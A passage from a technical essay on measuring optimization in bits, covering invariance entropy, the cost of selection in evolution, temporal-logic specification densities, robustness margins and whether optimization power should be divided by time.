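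Bušić and Meyn divide the state into a part that the controller influences and a part that nature determines, and hold nature's probabilities fixed. Todorov's simple solution no longer applies, so they compute the solution using a differential equation. In an example with more than 1,000 states, the computation took less than an hour on a laptop. Restricting the available interventions can't reduce the smallest change needed to keep the system in the region. The improbability score is therefore still a lower bound on that change, but a real controller may need a much larger one or may be unable to guarantee success.

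### How much a controller has to know

Seeing nature's coin saved half a bit of change, but keeping an unstable system in a region can require information, because the right action depends on where the system is. Kawan (2020) explains in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* that a controller that receives *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations, and so can choose among at most 2ⁿ sequences of actions.

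Colonius and Kawan turned this observation into a measure called invariance entropy. Let *r*(*n*) be the smallest number of action sequences such that, for every starting state in the region, at least one of them keeps the system inside for *n* steps. Then

invariance entropy = the limit of (1/*n*) log₂ *r*(*n*) as *n* grows.

*r*(*n*) counts sequences that the controller chooses at the start and does not revise. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) explains that the limit is nevertheless the smallest data rate from sensor to controller above which the controller can keep the system in the region. For linear systems, the data-rate theorem gives this rate as the sum of log₂ |λ| over all eigenvalues λ with |λ| > 1, where each eigenvalue is a factor by which the uncontrolled system stretches or shrinks in some direction. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain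 Control Systems* (2017) establishes a corresponding tight lower bound on the data rate when the system's response to an action is uncertain.

Suppose the state is a number x that must stay between −1 and 1. At each step x doubles, and the controller then adds or subtracts 1. Subtracting when x is positive and adding when x is negative keeps x in this range. The controller needs only the sign of x, so one bit per step is enough. For example, 0.3 doubles to 0.6, and subtracting 1 gives −0.4. The next two steps give 0.2 and −0.6.

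No scheme can use less than one bit per step in the long run. Under any fixed sequence of *n* actions, the distance between two states grows by a factor of 2ⁿ. If both stay in the region, they end at most 2 apart, so they started at most 2/2ⁿ apart. One sequence therefore works only for starting points in an interval no longer than 2/2ⁿ. The whole region has length 2, so covering it takes at least 2ⁿ sequences, and the invariance entropy is exactly one bit per step. The data-rate theorem gives the same answer, log₂ 2 = 1.

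If the baseline chooses the signs by tossing a fair coin, the system survives each step with probability 1/2, because one sign keeps x inside the region and the other sends it out, except when x is exactly zero. The escape rate is therefore one bit per step. The smallest change that guarantees survival is also one bit per step, because the controller must replace each coin toss with a definite choice. All three quantities are equal in this example.

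*Invariance entropy, quasi-stationary measures and control sets* (Colonius, 2017) connects random actions and information more generally. Colonius puts a probability distribution on the actions and takes a quasi-stationary distribution of the resulting random process. He then defines a version of invariance entropy that requires the system to stay in the region only from almost all starting states under that quasi-stationary distribution. This version is never larger than the original, and it is zero if the random actions never take the system out of the region.

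In the example, the score equals the information the controller needs, but this is a special case. Suppose a clamp could hold the memoryless process inside its region. The same action would then work from every starting state inside, so the controller would need no information about the system's state, but each further step would still score 3 bits. Conversely, if the baseline for the doubling system already includes a working controller, staying inside the region scores 0 bits, but that controller still needs one bit of information per step.

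Instability doesn't always create a need for information either. If doubling takes place on a circle, nearby points separate just as fast, but none can leave the circle. Kawan proves that, for a class of chaotic systems, the required data rate is at least the total instability minus the part that does not lead out of the region. The proof starts from the rate at which volume escapes from the region's surroundings, much as the argument about intervals does.

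The need for information can also arise without instability. *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (Yao, 2026) constructs a system whose starting state stores an endless sequence of plus and minus signs. To stay exactly in the target set, the controller must match one sign per unit of time, which requires one bit each time. But the effect of a mismatch shrinks exponentially, so if the system may stray by any fixed distance, however small, only a finite number of signs matter and the long-run rate is zero. The construction settles a question that had been open for more than fifteen years by showing that the rate for staying exactly inside, even when finite, can differ from the rate for staying arbitrarily close.

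### Gaining and keeping information in evolution

Natural selection is an undesigned controller, and its effort can also be measured. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare populations under selection with populations that change only through mutation and chance. The relative entropy between the distributions for the two cases, at a given time, is the information that selection has accumulated. They measure this information for the composition of the population, for a randomly chosen genotype, and for that genotype's traits. The amount stays the same or falls at each step in that order.

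Each generation of *N* individuals has parents drawn from the one before. Selection makes fitter individuals more likely to be drawn. The cost of selection, *C*, is the relative entropy between a draw with selection and a draw without it. Since there are *N* draws, or 2*N* if each individual has two selected parents, Hledík and colleagues obtain the bound

information gained in one generation ≤ *kN* × (average *C*), with *k* = 1 or 2.

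The proof divides the relative entropy of a whole history in two ways. Forward in time, it equals the information at the start plus the cost of control in each generation. Backward in time, it equals the information at the end plus a remainder that reflects selection's effect on the route to that state. The remainder cannot be negative, so the gain in information cannot exceed the total cost of control.

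Suppose one individual in a population of 100 carries a beneficial gene variant. Without selection or further mutation, the variant spreads to everyone with probability 1/100, so guaranteeing that it does scores 6.6 bits. The strongest possible selection lets only the carrier reproduce. Each of the 100 draws is then a 6.6-bit change, for a total of 664 bits. Almost all of this change is excess, because the goal did not require the variant to take over in a single generation. This method accumulates 1 bit per unit of *C*, whereas very weak selection can accumulate up to *N* bits per unit, where *N* is the population size, here 100. Earlier work that ignored chance found much stricter limits because it corresponds to the 1-bit case.

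Keeping information is a different problem, because mutations continually erode it. When selection and mutation balance, the information no longer grows, but selection still has a cost in every generation. For one gene with two variants, Hledík and colleagues find how much information selection can maintain per unit of *C* in each generation, where μ is the mutation rate:

| | Formula | With *N* = 100 and μ = 0.0001 |
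|---|---|---|
| Strong selection | ln 2/μ | about 6,900 bits |
| Weak selection | *N*/[μ(1 + 4*N*μ)] | about 960,000 bits |

Strong selection removes every harmful mutation as soon as it arises, while weak selection only makes such mutations less likely to persist, so many remain. Weak selection therefore keeps little information at any one gene, but it also takes little to maintain that information.

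One simulation tested whether many weak effects add up, using 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining genes. Selection maintained 88 bits of information about a trait to which all the genes contributed equally. Each gene held only about 0.088 bits, which corresponds to the better variant having a frequency of about two-thirds instead of one-half. Maintaining this information required an average of 0.0012 bits of selection per draw, or roughly 0.1 bits per generation for the whole population.

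Without recombination, the simulated populations maintained less information at any given cost, and earlier work had found a ceiling of the order of ln(*N*)/μ bits even at unlimited cost. The bound on accumulation holds for populations with many interacting genes, but there is no general bound on maintenance yet, only results from particular models.

Blocking the persistent process's exits is a similar kind of ongoing work. A score for the whole history includes this work, unlike a score for the present state.

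### Return after a disturbance

The improbability score and the two measures of effort all concern the histories that a system follows or has to follow. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, focuses instead on how a system responds to disturbances. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad set of states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, and continues to do so despite disturbances. For example, a program can calculate the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program will still arrive at the right answer.

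Flint's definition is closer to Yudkowsky's improbability measure than Flint's contrast between them suggests, because calling a target small compared with its basin already requires a measure of size. If the target fills 1/8 of the basin, it scores 3 bits under a baseline that picks a state uniformly from the basin. Flint also requires the system to return to the target after a perturbation.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes and returns there after a push. Its improbability score depends on the baseline. The score is 3 bits if the baseline places the ball at random and the bottom is 1/8 of the valley, but zero if the baseline includes gravity and friction, because the ball then always reaches the bottom.

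A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom contributes nothing in an undisturbed valley, because the ball would get there anyway. Flint still counts the system with the robot as more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also brings new weaknesses, because a small change to its code could reverse its goal. The last column below gives the robot's active information, with the ball alone as the baseline, assuming that the ball gets past a barrier by itself one time in eight.

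| Disturbance | Ball alone | Ball with robot | Robot's active information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a push up the slope | Reaches the bottom | Reaches the bottom | 0 bits |
| A barrier in the way | Usually gets stuck | Reaches the bottom | 3 bits |
| Somebody cuts the robot's wires | No robot to damage | Reaches the bottom | 0 bits |
| Somebody reverses the robot's goal | No robot to damage | Ends at the highest point | −∞ |

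A baseline with disturbances can therefore capture some of the robustness Flint has in mind, but it needs a probability for each disturbance. If nothing else goes wrong, the robot's active information is 0.83 bits when a barrier appears half the time and 0.01 bits when one appears once in a hundred times. Flint's robustness is the same in both cases, because it depends on how many ways one can disturb the system and how large a disturbance the system can absorb. This makes it better suited to rare emergencies, but it does not yield a single number, and someone still has to decide which disturbances matter.

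The two approaches can rank systems in opposite orders. In the doubling system, the controller acts at every step, and staying inside the target scores one bit per step against random signs. But if a push takes x to 1.2, subtracting 1 after each doubling gives 1.4, then 1.8, then 2.6, and x never returns. The basin is no larger than the target, so the system doesn't meet Flint's definition. The ball in the valley does meet it, although the ball needs no controller and scores zero once gravity is part of the baseline.

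## How many bits does a temporal-logic specification carry?

Arriving by a deadline, following a tube and staying in a region each needed a success event of its own. Linear temporal logic is a formal language that can describe all of them, as well as goals that combine several conditions. Its simplest statements concern a single step, such as *p*, "the system is in the target region". The words "and", "or" and "not" combine statements, and four operators place them in time:

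- next *p*: *p* is true at the following step;
- eventually *p*: *p* is true now or at some later step;
- always *p*: *p* is true now and at every later step;
- *a* until *b*: *b* is true now or at some later step, and *a* is true at every step before that.

The last three can also have time bounds, such as "by step 10". The histories that satisfy a formula form a success event, so the formula has an improbability score. In the table below, A is the best state of the eight-state system and B is the worst.

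| Goal | Formula | Memoryless process | Persistent process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the region by step 10 | eventually *p*, by step 10 | 0.44 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Hold it from step 5 to step 10 | always *p*, from step 5 to step 10 | 18.00 bits | 3.52 bits |
| Settle in it for good | eventually always *p* | infinite | infinite |
| Visit A before B | (not B) until A | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |

Visiting A before B scores one bit because the baseline treats the two states alike and eventually visits both, so it reaches A first half the time. With a deadline at step 10, this specification becomes the reach-avoid goal that scored 1.08 and 2.42 bits. Settling in the region also has a bounded version, which requires the system to enter by step 5 and stay until step 10. This is the same event as holding the region from step 5 to step 10, since a system that enters earlier and stays is also inside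 during those steps.

### From a formula to a larger state

To find a formula's probability, one can translate it into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the history step by step and records what matters for the formula. The system's state and the automaton's record together form an enlarged state. The formula is true if the record ends in an accepting condition, so the last enlarged state is enough to determine whether the formula holds for the whole history.

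Take the goal of being inside the region at two successive steps, at some time within the first four. A target tube can't express it, because any successive pair will do. The automaton needs three records:

| Record | Next step inside | Next step outside |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Halfway | Waiting |
| Halfway | Done | Waiting |
| Done | Done | Done |

We can calculate the probability of finishing in "done" by working backwards, as with deadlines and tubes. Under the memoryless process, each entry below combines two entries from the row above it, adding 1/8 of the entry for the record after a step inside to 7/8 of the entry for the record after a step outside.

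| Steps left | Waiting | Halfway | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 3 | 15/512 | 71/512 | 1 |
| 4 | 11/256 | not needed | 1 |

The automaton starts in "waiting" with four steps left, so the probability is 11/256 and the score is 4.54 bits. Under the persistent process, the next step's probabilities depend on whether the system is now inside. The record already shows this until the goal is met, so the same method applies and gives a probability of 0.133, or 2.92 bits.

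*Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) sets out this calculation for any Markov chain. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the history and the square of the number of enlarged states. The calculation is therefore manageable for long histories but may not be for long formulas, because the automaton can grow exponentially with the number of "and"s and "or"s.

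A finite record cannot settle every formula. Ten steps can confirm "eventually *p*" but not refute it, and they can refute "always *p*" but not confirm it. They can neither confirm nor refute "always eventually *p*", which requires *p* to be true infinitely often. Xu and colleagues leave out formulas of the last kind, and count an "always" formula as satisfied if the history hasn't violated it so far.

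### The share of histories that satisfy a formula

Without a specified baseline, one can count histories. Finkbeiner and Torfah (2017), in *The Density of Linear-time Properties*, count "lassos", infinite histories that consist of a finite opening followed by a loop that repeats forever. They find the share of lassos satisfying a formula among those whose opening and loop together have *n* steps. The formula's density is the limit of this share as *n* grows. For temporal-logic formulas, this density equals the probability under a baseline that, at each step, chooses among all combinations of true and false with equal probability, independently of the past.

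With two basic statements, *a* and *b*, their first examples are:

| Formula | Density | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b*, then *b* | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| *a* until *b* | 2/3 | 0.58 bits |
| always (*a*, and next *b*) | 0 | infinite |

The first formula fixes three independent statements, each true half the time, and leaves everything else open.

For the second, let *x* be the probability of success. At the first step, *b* is true with probability 1/2, and the formula is then satisfied. With probability 1/4, *b* is false but *a* is true, and the situation at the next step is the same as at the start. With the remaining probability of 1/4, both are false and the formula has failed. Therefore

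*x* = 1/2 + *x*/4, so *x* = 2/3.

The third formula requires *a* at every step and *b* at every step after the first. Each step after the first adds 2 bits, so over infinitely many steps the total is infinite.

Finkbeiner and Torfah prove that the density exists for every property that a finite automaton on infinite histories can recognize, including every property expressible in linear temporal logic. They also construct a property outside this class that has no density, because its share of lassos rises and falls forever without converging.

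Even without a limit, the share has bounds, because some beginnings guarantee success and others guarantee failure. As *n* grows, neither group's share can shrink, because extending such a beginning doesn't change the result. For "*a* until *b*", three steps are enough to guarantee success in 65.6% of cases and failure in 32.8%, so the score is between 0.57 and 0.61 bits.

The share at a finite *n* can differ greatly from the limit. "Eventually always *p*" has density 0, but about one lasso in *n* satisfies it, because when the loop is short, *p* has to hold only at the few steps that repeat forever. Among lassos of 1,000 steps, the formula would score only about 10 bits. This follows from assuming that histories repeat, so the finite shares are a poor guide for systems whose histories don't.

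How hard the density is to compute depends on how the property is given:

| Question | Temporal-logic formula | Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | Deterministic parity automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the density? | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | P |
| Is it above 0 (a finite score)? | PSPACE-complete | P-complete | NL-complete |
| Is it below 1 (a score above zero)? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NL-complete |

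A deterministic automaton has at most one move for each input, while a nondeterministic one may have several. "Büchi" and "parity" are two rules for accepting infinite histories. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, and EXPTIME those solvable in exponential time. PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory, and NL problems need only logarithmic memory on a nondeterministic machine. "Complete" problems are the hardest in their class. The main difficulty is turning the formula into a suitable automaton, since the density is easy to compute from a deterministic one.

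### Why unbounded operators give zero or infinity

Finkbeiner and Torfah also show that a formula's outermost operators alone often determine its density. Let ψ be a condition on a fixed number of steps that is neither certain nor impossible.

| Formula | Density | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ψ | between 0 and 1 | positive and finite |
| eventually ψ, or always eventually ψ | 1 | 0 bits |
| always ψ, or eventually always ψ | 0 | infinite |

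These rules can shorten a calculation. In one of the paper's examples, a long formula contains an alternative that requires "always *b*", which has density 0, and an extra condition with density 1. Dropping the alternative and the extra condition leaves "*a* now or *b* next", which has density 3/4, or 0.42 bits.

The running example behaves the same way even though its persistent baseline isn't uniform. Both processes enter the region and leave it sooner or later, so "eventually *p*" scores 0 bits and "always *p*" scores infinitely many. The scores don't distinguish a system that arrives at step 2 from one that arrives after a million steps. Baselines that can get stuck are an exception, as are many "until" formulas, because chance can determine early and permanently whether the formula holds.

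One repair is to put bounds on the operators, but an unbounded operator outside a bounded one can undo it. Asarin, Blockelet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic behaviour in temporal logic*, compare "always eventually *p*" with "always, *p* within *t* steps". A random history satisfies the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, however large *t* is, because a gap longer than *t* occurs at some point. They propose measuring a formula's entropy instead, the rate at which the number of possible beginnings grows:

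entropy = the limit (more exactly, the upper limit) of (1/*n*) log₂ (number of *n*-step beginnings that some satisfying history has).

With one basic statement there are 2ⁿ possible beginnings, so the entropy is at most 1 bit per step. Under a uniform baseline, 1 minus the entropy is the long-run score per step for not yet having ruled out success. The results for "always, *p* within *t* steps" are:

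| Longest gap allowed between steps with *p* | Entropy | Score per step |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0 | 1 bit |
| 1 step | 0.694 | 0.306 bits |
| 2 steps | 0.879 | 0.121 bits |
| 3 steps | 0.947 | 0.053 bits |
| Any finite gap | 1 | 0 bits |

The score now falls gradually as the requirement weakens. In the running example, allowing the system to leave the region for one step at a time lowers the rate from 3 bits per step to 1.33 under the memoryless process. Under the persistent process, the rate falls only from 0.105 to 0.104, because a system that has left the region seldom returns at the next step.

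Entropy does not solve the problem for every formula. "Eventually always *p*" has entropy 1 and scores 0 bits per step, because any beginning can still lead to success. "By step *t*, always *p*" has entropy 0 and scores 1 bit per step, however large *t* is. Asarin and colleagues note that entropy measures only a property's safety component, the part that a finite history can violate. Someone has to set a deadline for the part that a history can always still fulfill later.

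Discounting replaces the fixed deadline with a gradual loss of credit. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, use a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1 and in which distant events count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, "eventually *p*" has the value 0.9 if a history reaches *p* at step 2 and 0.39 if it does so at step 10. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) traces the idea to discounted versions of computation tree logic, which describes branching futures, and reports that discounted linear temporal logic can express more. *Discounting in LTL* (2014) adds a variant in which values tend to a number such as 1/2 instead of 0, for someone ambivalent about the distant future. These values grade single histories and are not probabilities, but the average value of "eventually *p*" over the baseline is the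 probability of arriving before a random deadline, which gave 0.77 bits for the memoryless process and 2.34 for the persistent one.

### Learning which formula is informative

Instead of starting with a formula, Xu and colleagues start with a set of recorded histories and a baseline, and look for the formula that best describes how the two differ. To calculate a formula's information gain, they find the smallest change to the baseline, measured in relative entropy, that would make the formula true as often as it is in the records. They then divide that relative entropy by the number of steps in a history. If every recorded history satisfies the formula, the gain is the improbability score per step. *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same kind of measure to extract formulas from labeled histories.

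The gain is also positive when a formula is true less often than the baseline predicts, so Xu and colleagues require the formula to be true of a minimum share of the records. They also limit the formula's length, because a long enough formula could describe the records too specifically to be readable.

One test used 100 simulated histories of a number that moves between 1 and 10, with two unusual patterns planted in them. The formula "at least 9 at steps 51 and 52" was true of 63% of the histories, compared with 14% under the baseline, for a gain of 0.90 bits per history. Another formula, which required a value of 2 or less to keep recurring within 96 steps, was true of 99%, but it gained only 0.30 bits because its baseline probability was 78%. The search eventually recovered both planted patterns.

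Another test examined the policy of an agent playing a robber, who tries to reach one of three banks while misleading a cop about which one. From 192 simulated histories of 100 steps each, the method inferred rules such as "whenever the robber is in this area and the cop expects a raid on bank 3, the robber is in a certain smaller area within two steps". This rule held in 99.5% of the histories and had a baseline probability of about 6 in 10¹⁶, or 50.7 bits.

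The score is high partly because the baseline is weak. The baseline puts the robber in a random place at each step, independently of where he was before, much like the memoryless process. Real movement is continuous, so even an aimless robber would often be near the same place two steps later. A random walk would be a fairer baseline for judging the policy and would probably give a far lower score.

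Another weakness of rules of the form "whenever *c*, then *e*", as Xu and colleagues point out, is that a history in which *c* never happens satisfies them. One of the inferred rules had a baseline score of 15.9 bits and was true of 98% of the histories, but its condition held in only 0.07% of the recorded states. Xu and colleagues therefore require the condition to occur at least once in the data and give some preference to rules whose conditions occur often.

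In the running example, the rule "whenever the system is inside, it is also inside at the next step" scores 1.70 bits over ten steps of the memoryless process, if the last step is exempt. About 86% of the baseline histories that satisfy the rule never enter the region. Adding "and it enters at least once" raises the score to 4.51 bits. Requiring every history to enter the region is stricter than requiring only that some history in the data does, and it suits a measure of success better.

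### Margin is not improbability

Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to numerical quantities, with basic statements such as "the temperature is at least 20 °C". It usually has its own score, called robustness, which measures the margin by which a history satisfies or violates a formula.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define a history's robustness degree as its distance from the nearest histories with the opposite truth value, made negative if the history violates the formula. The distance between two histories is the largest difference between them at any moment. In a two-step example, the value must be from 1 to 2 until it is at least 0 but below 1. The history 1, 0.5 satisfies this with a margin of 0.5. The history 1.7, 1.3 fails by 0.3, because lowering the second value by just over 0.3 would satisfy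 the formula.

Computing this distance directly is usually impractical, so Fainekos and Pappas estimate it from the formula's parts. They score each basic statement by its signed distance from the threshold. "And" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" the highest. The estimate never overstates the margin, but it can understate it. For the history (1, 0.5), the estimate is 0 instead of 0.5, because the first value lies on the border between the two ranges, even though crossing that border would do no harm.

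Margins can also measure tolerance to shifts in time. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) distinguishes left and right time robustness, one for each direction of shift. In *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, Schön and Lindemann (2026) show that a margin in value and a margin in time cannot replace each other, and that even reporting both can mislead. Suppose a value must reach at least 5 at some step from 4 to 8, and that it is 9 at step 6 and 6 at all other steps. The requirement still holds after an error of up to 4 in value or a shift of any length in time, but it can fail when the two are combined. If the error can be as large as 4, the shift must be at most two steps, and if the shift can be any length, the error must be at most 1. Schön and Lindemann therefore report the whole set of best trade-offs, and apply the method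 to the flight path of a simulated F-16 and to recorded road traffic.

None of these margins depends on a baseline, so they can rank achievements differently from the improbability score. A large margin means that the result is secure against disturbance, but the result may still have been easy to get. Suppose a room must stay above 15 °C for ten hours on a summer day when it would be 25 °C anyway. The margin is 10 degrees and the score is 0 bits. Now suppose a sample must be within 0.01 degrees of a set temperature at ten hourly readings, and that without control each reading would independently have a one-in-eight chance of being in that range. Success scores 30 bits, although the margin can't exceed 0.01 degrees.

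The margin can be combined with a baseline. In *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013) treat the margin as a random quantity with a distribution over histories. They simulated a chemical system that tends towards either a high or a low number of molecules. The formula required the number to reach 300 within 10 time units and then stay at or above 300 for another 15. About 46% of the runs satisfied it, which is 1.1 bits. The average margin was −53 molecules, but few runs were close to that. Successful runs averaged 170 and failed runs averaged −240. Bartocci and colleagues warn that the average margin can be high even when success is rare. For example, if one run in 100 succeeds by 1,000 and the others fail by 1, the average margin is about 9, even though success is rare enough to score 6.6 bits.

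The full distribution is more useful, because it turns a margin into a graded score, the improbability score for a margin at least as large as the observed one. Take the formula "at some point, stay at level *c* or above for three steps", and apply it to the peak, steady and investing histories of the eight-state system. The margin is the best level that the system held for three steps in a row, minus *c*. With independent draws from equally likely states over five steps, the scores are:

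| History | Best level held for three steps | Baseline probability of doing at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak: 4 8 2 2 2 | 2 | 0.837 | 0.26 bits |
| Steady: 4 4 4 5 5 | 4 | 0.427 | 1.23 bits |
| Investing: 4 1 5 6 7 | 5 | 0.250 | 2.00 bits |

Changing *c* or renumbering the states without changing their order doesn't affect these scores. But a formula that combines temperature with distance, or uses several thresholds, generally needs a common scale for comparing the margins, and a state ordering doesn't provide one.

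Margins also help show how far to trust a score. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, shows that small disturbances change the probability of satisfying a formula by at most the probability of histories with margins close to zero. Suppose 25% of baseline histories satisfy a formula, which is 2 bits, and 1% of baseline histories have margins so small that an error in the baseline model could reverse the result. The true probability is then between 24% and 26%, and the score is between 1.94 and 2.06 bits. The same 1% could matter far more for a rarer event. If only 1.1% of the histories satisfied the formula, the score could be anywhere from 5.6 to 10 bits.

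## What does "bits per unit of time" measure?

A success event can specify where a system must be and when. Altair proposes a simpler way to include time, by dividing by it. The 2023 toolbox draft reserves the term "optimization power" for relative optimization (the difference between two states' scores) divided by the time the change took, by analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit of time. Dovetail's *Optimization* adopts this usage, but Yudkowsky's earlier *Measuring Optimization Power* used the term for the total number of bits.

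A system that goes from the worst to the best of eight equally likely states gains 3 bits. Its power is 1 bit per step if this takes three steps, and 0.1 bits per step if it takes thirty.

### What the average leaves out

The intermediate scores cancel, so the average depends only on the first and last states and the elapsed time. Here are three histories of the eight-state system over four moves, with the states numbered from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

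| History | States | Bits gained at each move | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 4 5 6 7 8 | 0.32, 0.42, 0.58, 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Dip and recovery | 4 1 1 6 8 | −0.68, 0, 1.42, 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Rise and fall | 4 8 8 8 4 | 2.32, 0, 0, −2.32 | 0 |

The last system spent three steps in the best state, but those steps add nothing to its score. Similarly, a suitcase carried upstairs and back down has the same potential energy as before.

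The average also depends on when measurement stops. A system that reaches the best state in three steps and stays there has a power of 1 bit per step on arrival, 0.3 after ten steps and 0.03 after a hundred, although its state is just as good. The escape rate is also in bits per step, but it measures the improbability added by each further step of staying.

The average also ignores how fast the baseline would have arrived. Suppose a system starts outside the target region of the running example and enters it nine steps later. It gains 3 bits at 0.33 bits per step, whether the baseline is the memoryless or the persistent process. But the deadline score for arriving that early is 0.52 bits against the memoryless baseline and 3.53 bits against the persistent one. The deadline score is a better measure of quick arrival because it gives the baseline the same amount of time as the system.

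### What the shape of a curve can reveal

A curve of the score over the whole history preserves detail that is lost in the average. Altair's toolbox draft includes three such curves. Altair considers the exponential pattern extremely common and suspects that theorems could identify the systems that produce it. Another curve stays low and then shoots up, resembling a "fast takeoff". An agent might produce this curve by learning and gathering resources before using them all at once.

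How much these shapes reveal depends on the baseline. As *Draft: Introduction to optimization* notes, stretching the state axis doesn't change any score, as long as the states keep their order and probabilities. Moving probability between states does change the scores. The table follows a system that climbs one place per step from the worst state to the best, under three baselines. In the second, the total probability at or above a state halves with each place up. In the third, the best state has probability 1/1,024 and the others are equally likely.

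| Baseline | Score at steps 1 to 8 | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| All states equally likely | 0, 0.19, 0.42, 0.68, 1, 1.42, 2, 3 | Accelerating |
| Share halves with each place | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Straight line |
| Best state very rare | 0, 0.22, 0.48, 0.81, 1.22, 1.80, 2.80, 10 | Sudden late rise |

The same climb can therefore look like steady progress or like a takeoff. But a fixed baseline that gives every state some probability cannot change whether a move is up or down. The investor's curve is thus the most informative of the three because it dips before it overtakes the others, although a system that wanders at random also gets worse before it gets better.

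Altair's framework also allows the baseline to change with time, so even the sign of the rate doesn't reliably show whether the system is moving to better or worse states. If a system stays in one state while the share of the baseline that is at least as good falls from half to a quarter, its score rises by 1 bit.

### Trials, effort and clock speed

Time is only one of the resources a search uses. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* returned to the objection that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials or how many must run one after another. The commenter thought the score depended mostly on the size of the problem space, and asked why anyone should call it "power" rather than "factor".

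A later comment gave the example of compressing the human genome. Searching all programs smaller than 10 gigabytes is probably no harder than searching those smaller than 1 gigabyte, since one would start with the short ones. But if the baseline makes all programs equally likely, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution. Relative optimization avoids this problem only if the search starts with a working program and moves to a shorter one, because both shares then have the same denominator and the size of the space cancels.

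Another commenter separated power from effort. On this view, power is the effect a mind has on the world, regardless of how its search works. Effort depends on the searcher and is roughly the number of rounds of search times the resources each round uses. Altair's ratio mixes the two because it divides an effect by one of those resources.

Dividing bits by time would be harmless if bits grew in proportion to effort, but they often don't. One example is a blind search that draws states at random and keeps the best. The baseline is a single draw, and there are so many states that ties are negligible.

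| Trials | Average score of the best state found | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 0.011 |

Beyond the first few trials, doubling the number of trials adds about one bit. A search's rate is therefore more than 130 times lower after 1,000 trials than after one, so comparing two searches by their rates is misleading unless both ran for equally long or had to reach the same score.

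Richard Kennaway raised another difficulty when MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* reopened the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. He suggested that an agent's power should be measured in bits per second, but added that this would make it proportional to clock speed, and that a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent by running a billion times faster. The rate is proportional to clock speed when the task is fixed, but if the time is fixed instead, running the blind search a billion times faster adds only about 30 bits.

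Trivial work can also have an enormous rate. In an example from the 2008 comments, the task is to output ten million identical bits. Only two outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. A program that prints ten million ones in a hundredth of a second would have a power of about a billion bits per second. Producing a pleasant song of the same length seems much harder but scores less, because far more outputs qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. It would be harder than the song for a searcher that could only try outputs and learn whether they passed.

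The running time doesn't include the effort of finding that program. Yudkowsky's own ratio, as *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes it, can account for that effort, because the divisor may be either the resources needed or the amount of optimization that had already gone into the system.

Participants in a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, disagreed about whether the total needs correcting for time. One argued that the outcome already reflects time. If somebody will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search, it scores zero. Another replied that the time limit must still be stated somewhere, because an exhaustive search scores differently after ten minutes than after ten years. The first then agreed that the measure works for a particular system with its hardware and power supply, but not for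 an algorithm in the abstract. The time limit can be specified by including a deadline in the success event.

### Guaranteed progress and arrival times

Speed can also be measured without bits. A commenter on Flint's essay proposed judging an object that solves a task by how quickly it brings about the target and how well it withstands disturbances. The proposal doesn't include a rule for weighing speed against robustness, so it can't rank a fast but fragile system against a slow but robust one.

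Another commenter there objected to making time part of the definition of optimization. A program can find a function's minimum by solving an equation, without improving any intermediate guess. Its curve would be flat until the answer appeared. Arrival time still applies, because it depends only on when the answer appears.

Where chance is involved, the natural measure of speed is the expected arrival time. Researchers in program verification and in the analysis of search algorithms bound it in the same way. They give every state a distance from the target, which can be any number that is never negative. If the distance falls by at least *e* per step on average, from every state outside the target, then

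expected arrival time ≤ starting distance / *e*.

The classical way to prove that a program without randomness eventually finishes is to find a ranking function, a number that falls at every step. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) uses a probabilistic version that must fall by a minimum amount with a minimum probability. A distance that falls on average is called a ranking supermartingale, and *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) states the bound above for these. In the study of search algorithms, the same result is called the additive drift theorem. According to *Drift Analysis* (2017), Tweedie proved it in 1976, and others have rediscovered it many times.

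Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, introduces the theorem with a lottery winner who has a million dollars and spends 10,000 a day on average. The money lasts 100 days on average, even if the winner gains money in a casino on some days and bets more after a big win.

The proof is short. Let *X*ₜ be the distance after *t* steps and *T* the arrival time, and suppose the process stops on arrival. The process is still on its way after *t* steps with probability *P*(*T* > *t*), and in that case the next step reduces the distance by at least *e* on average. Therefore

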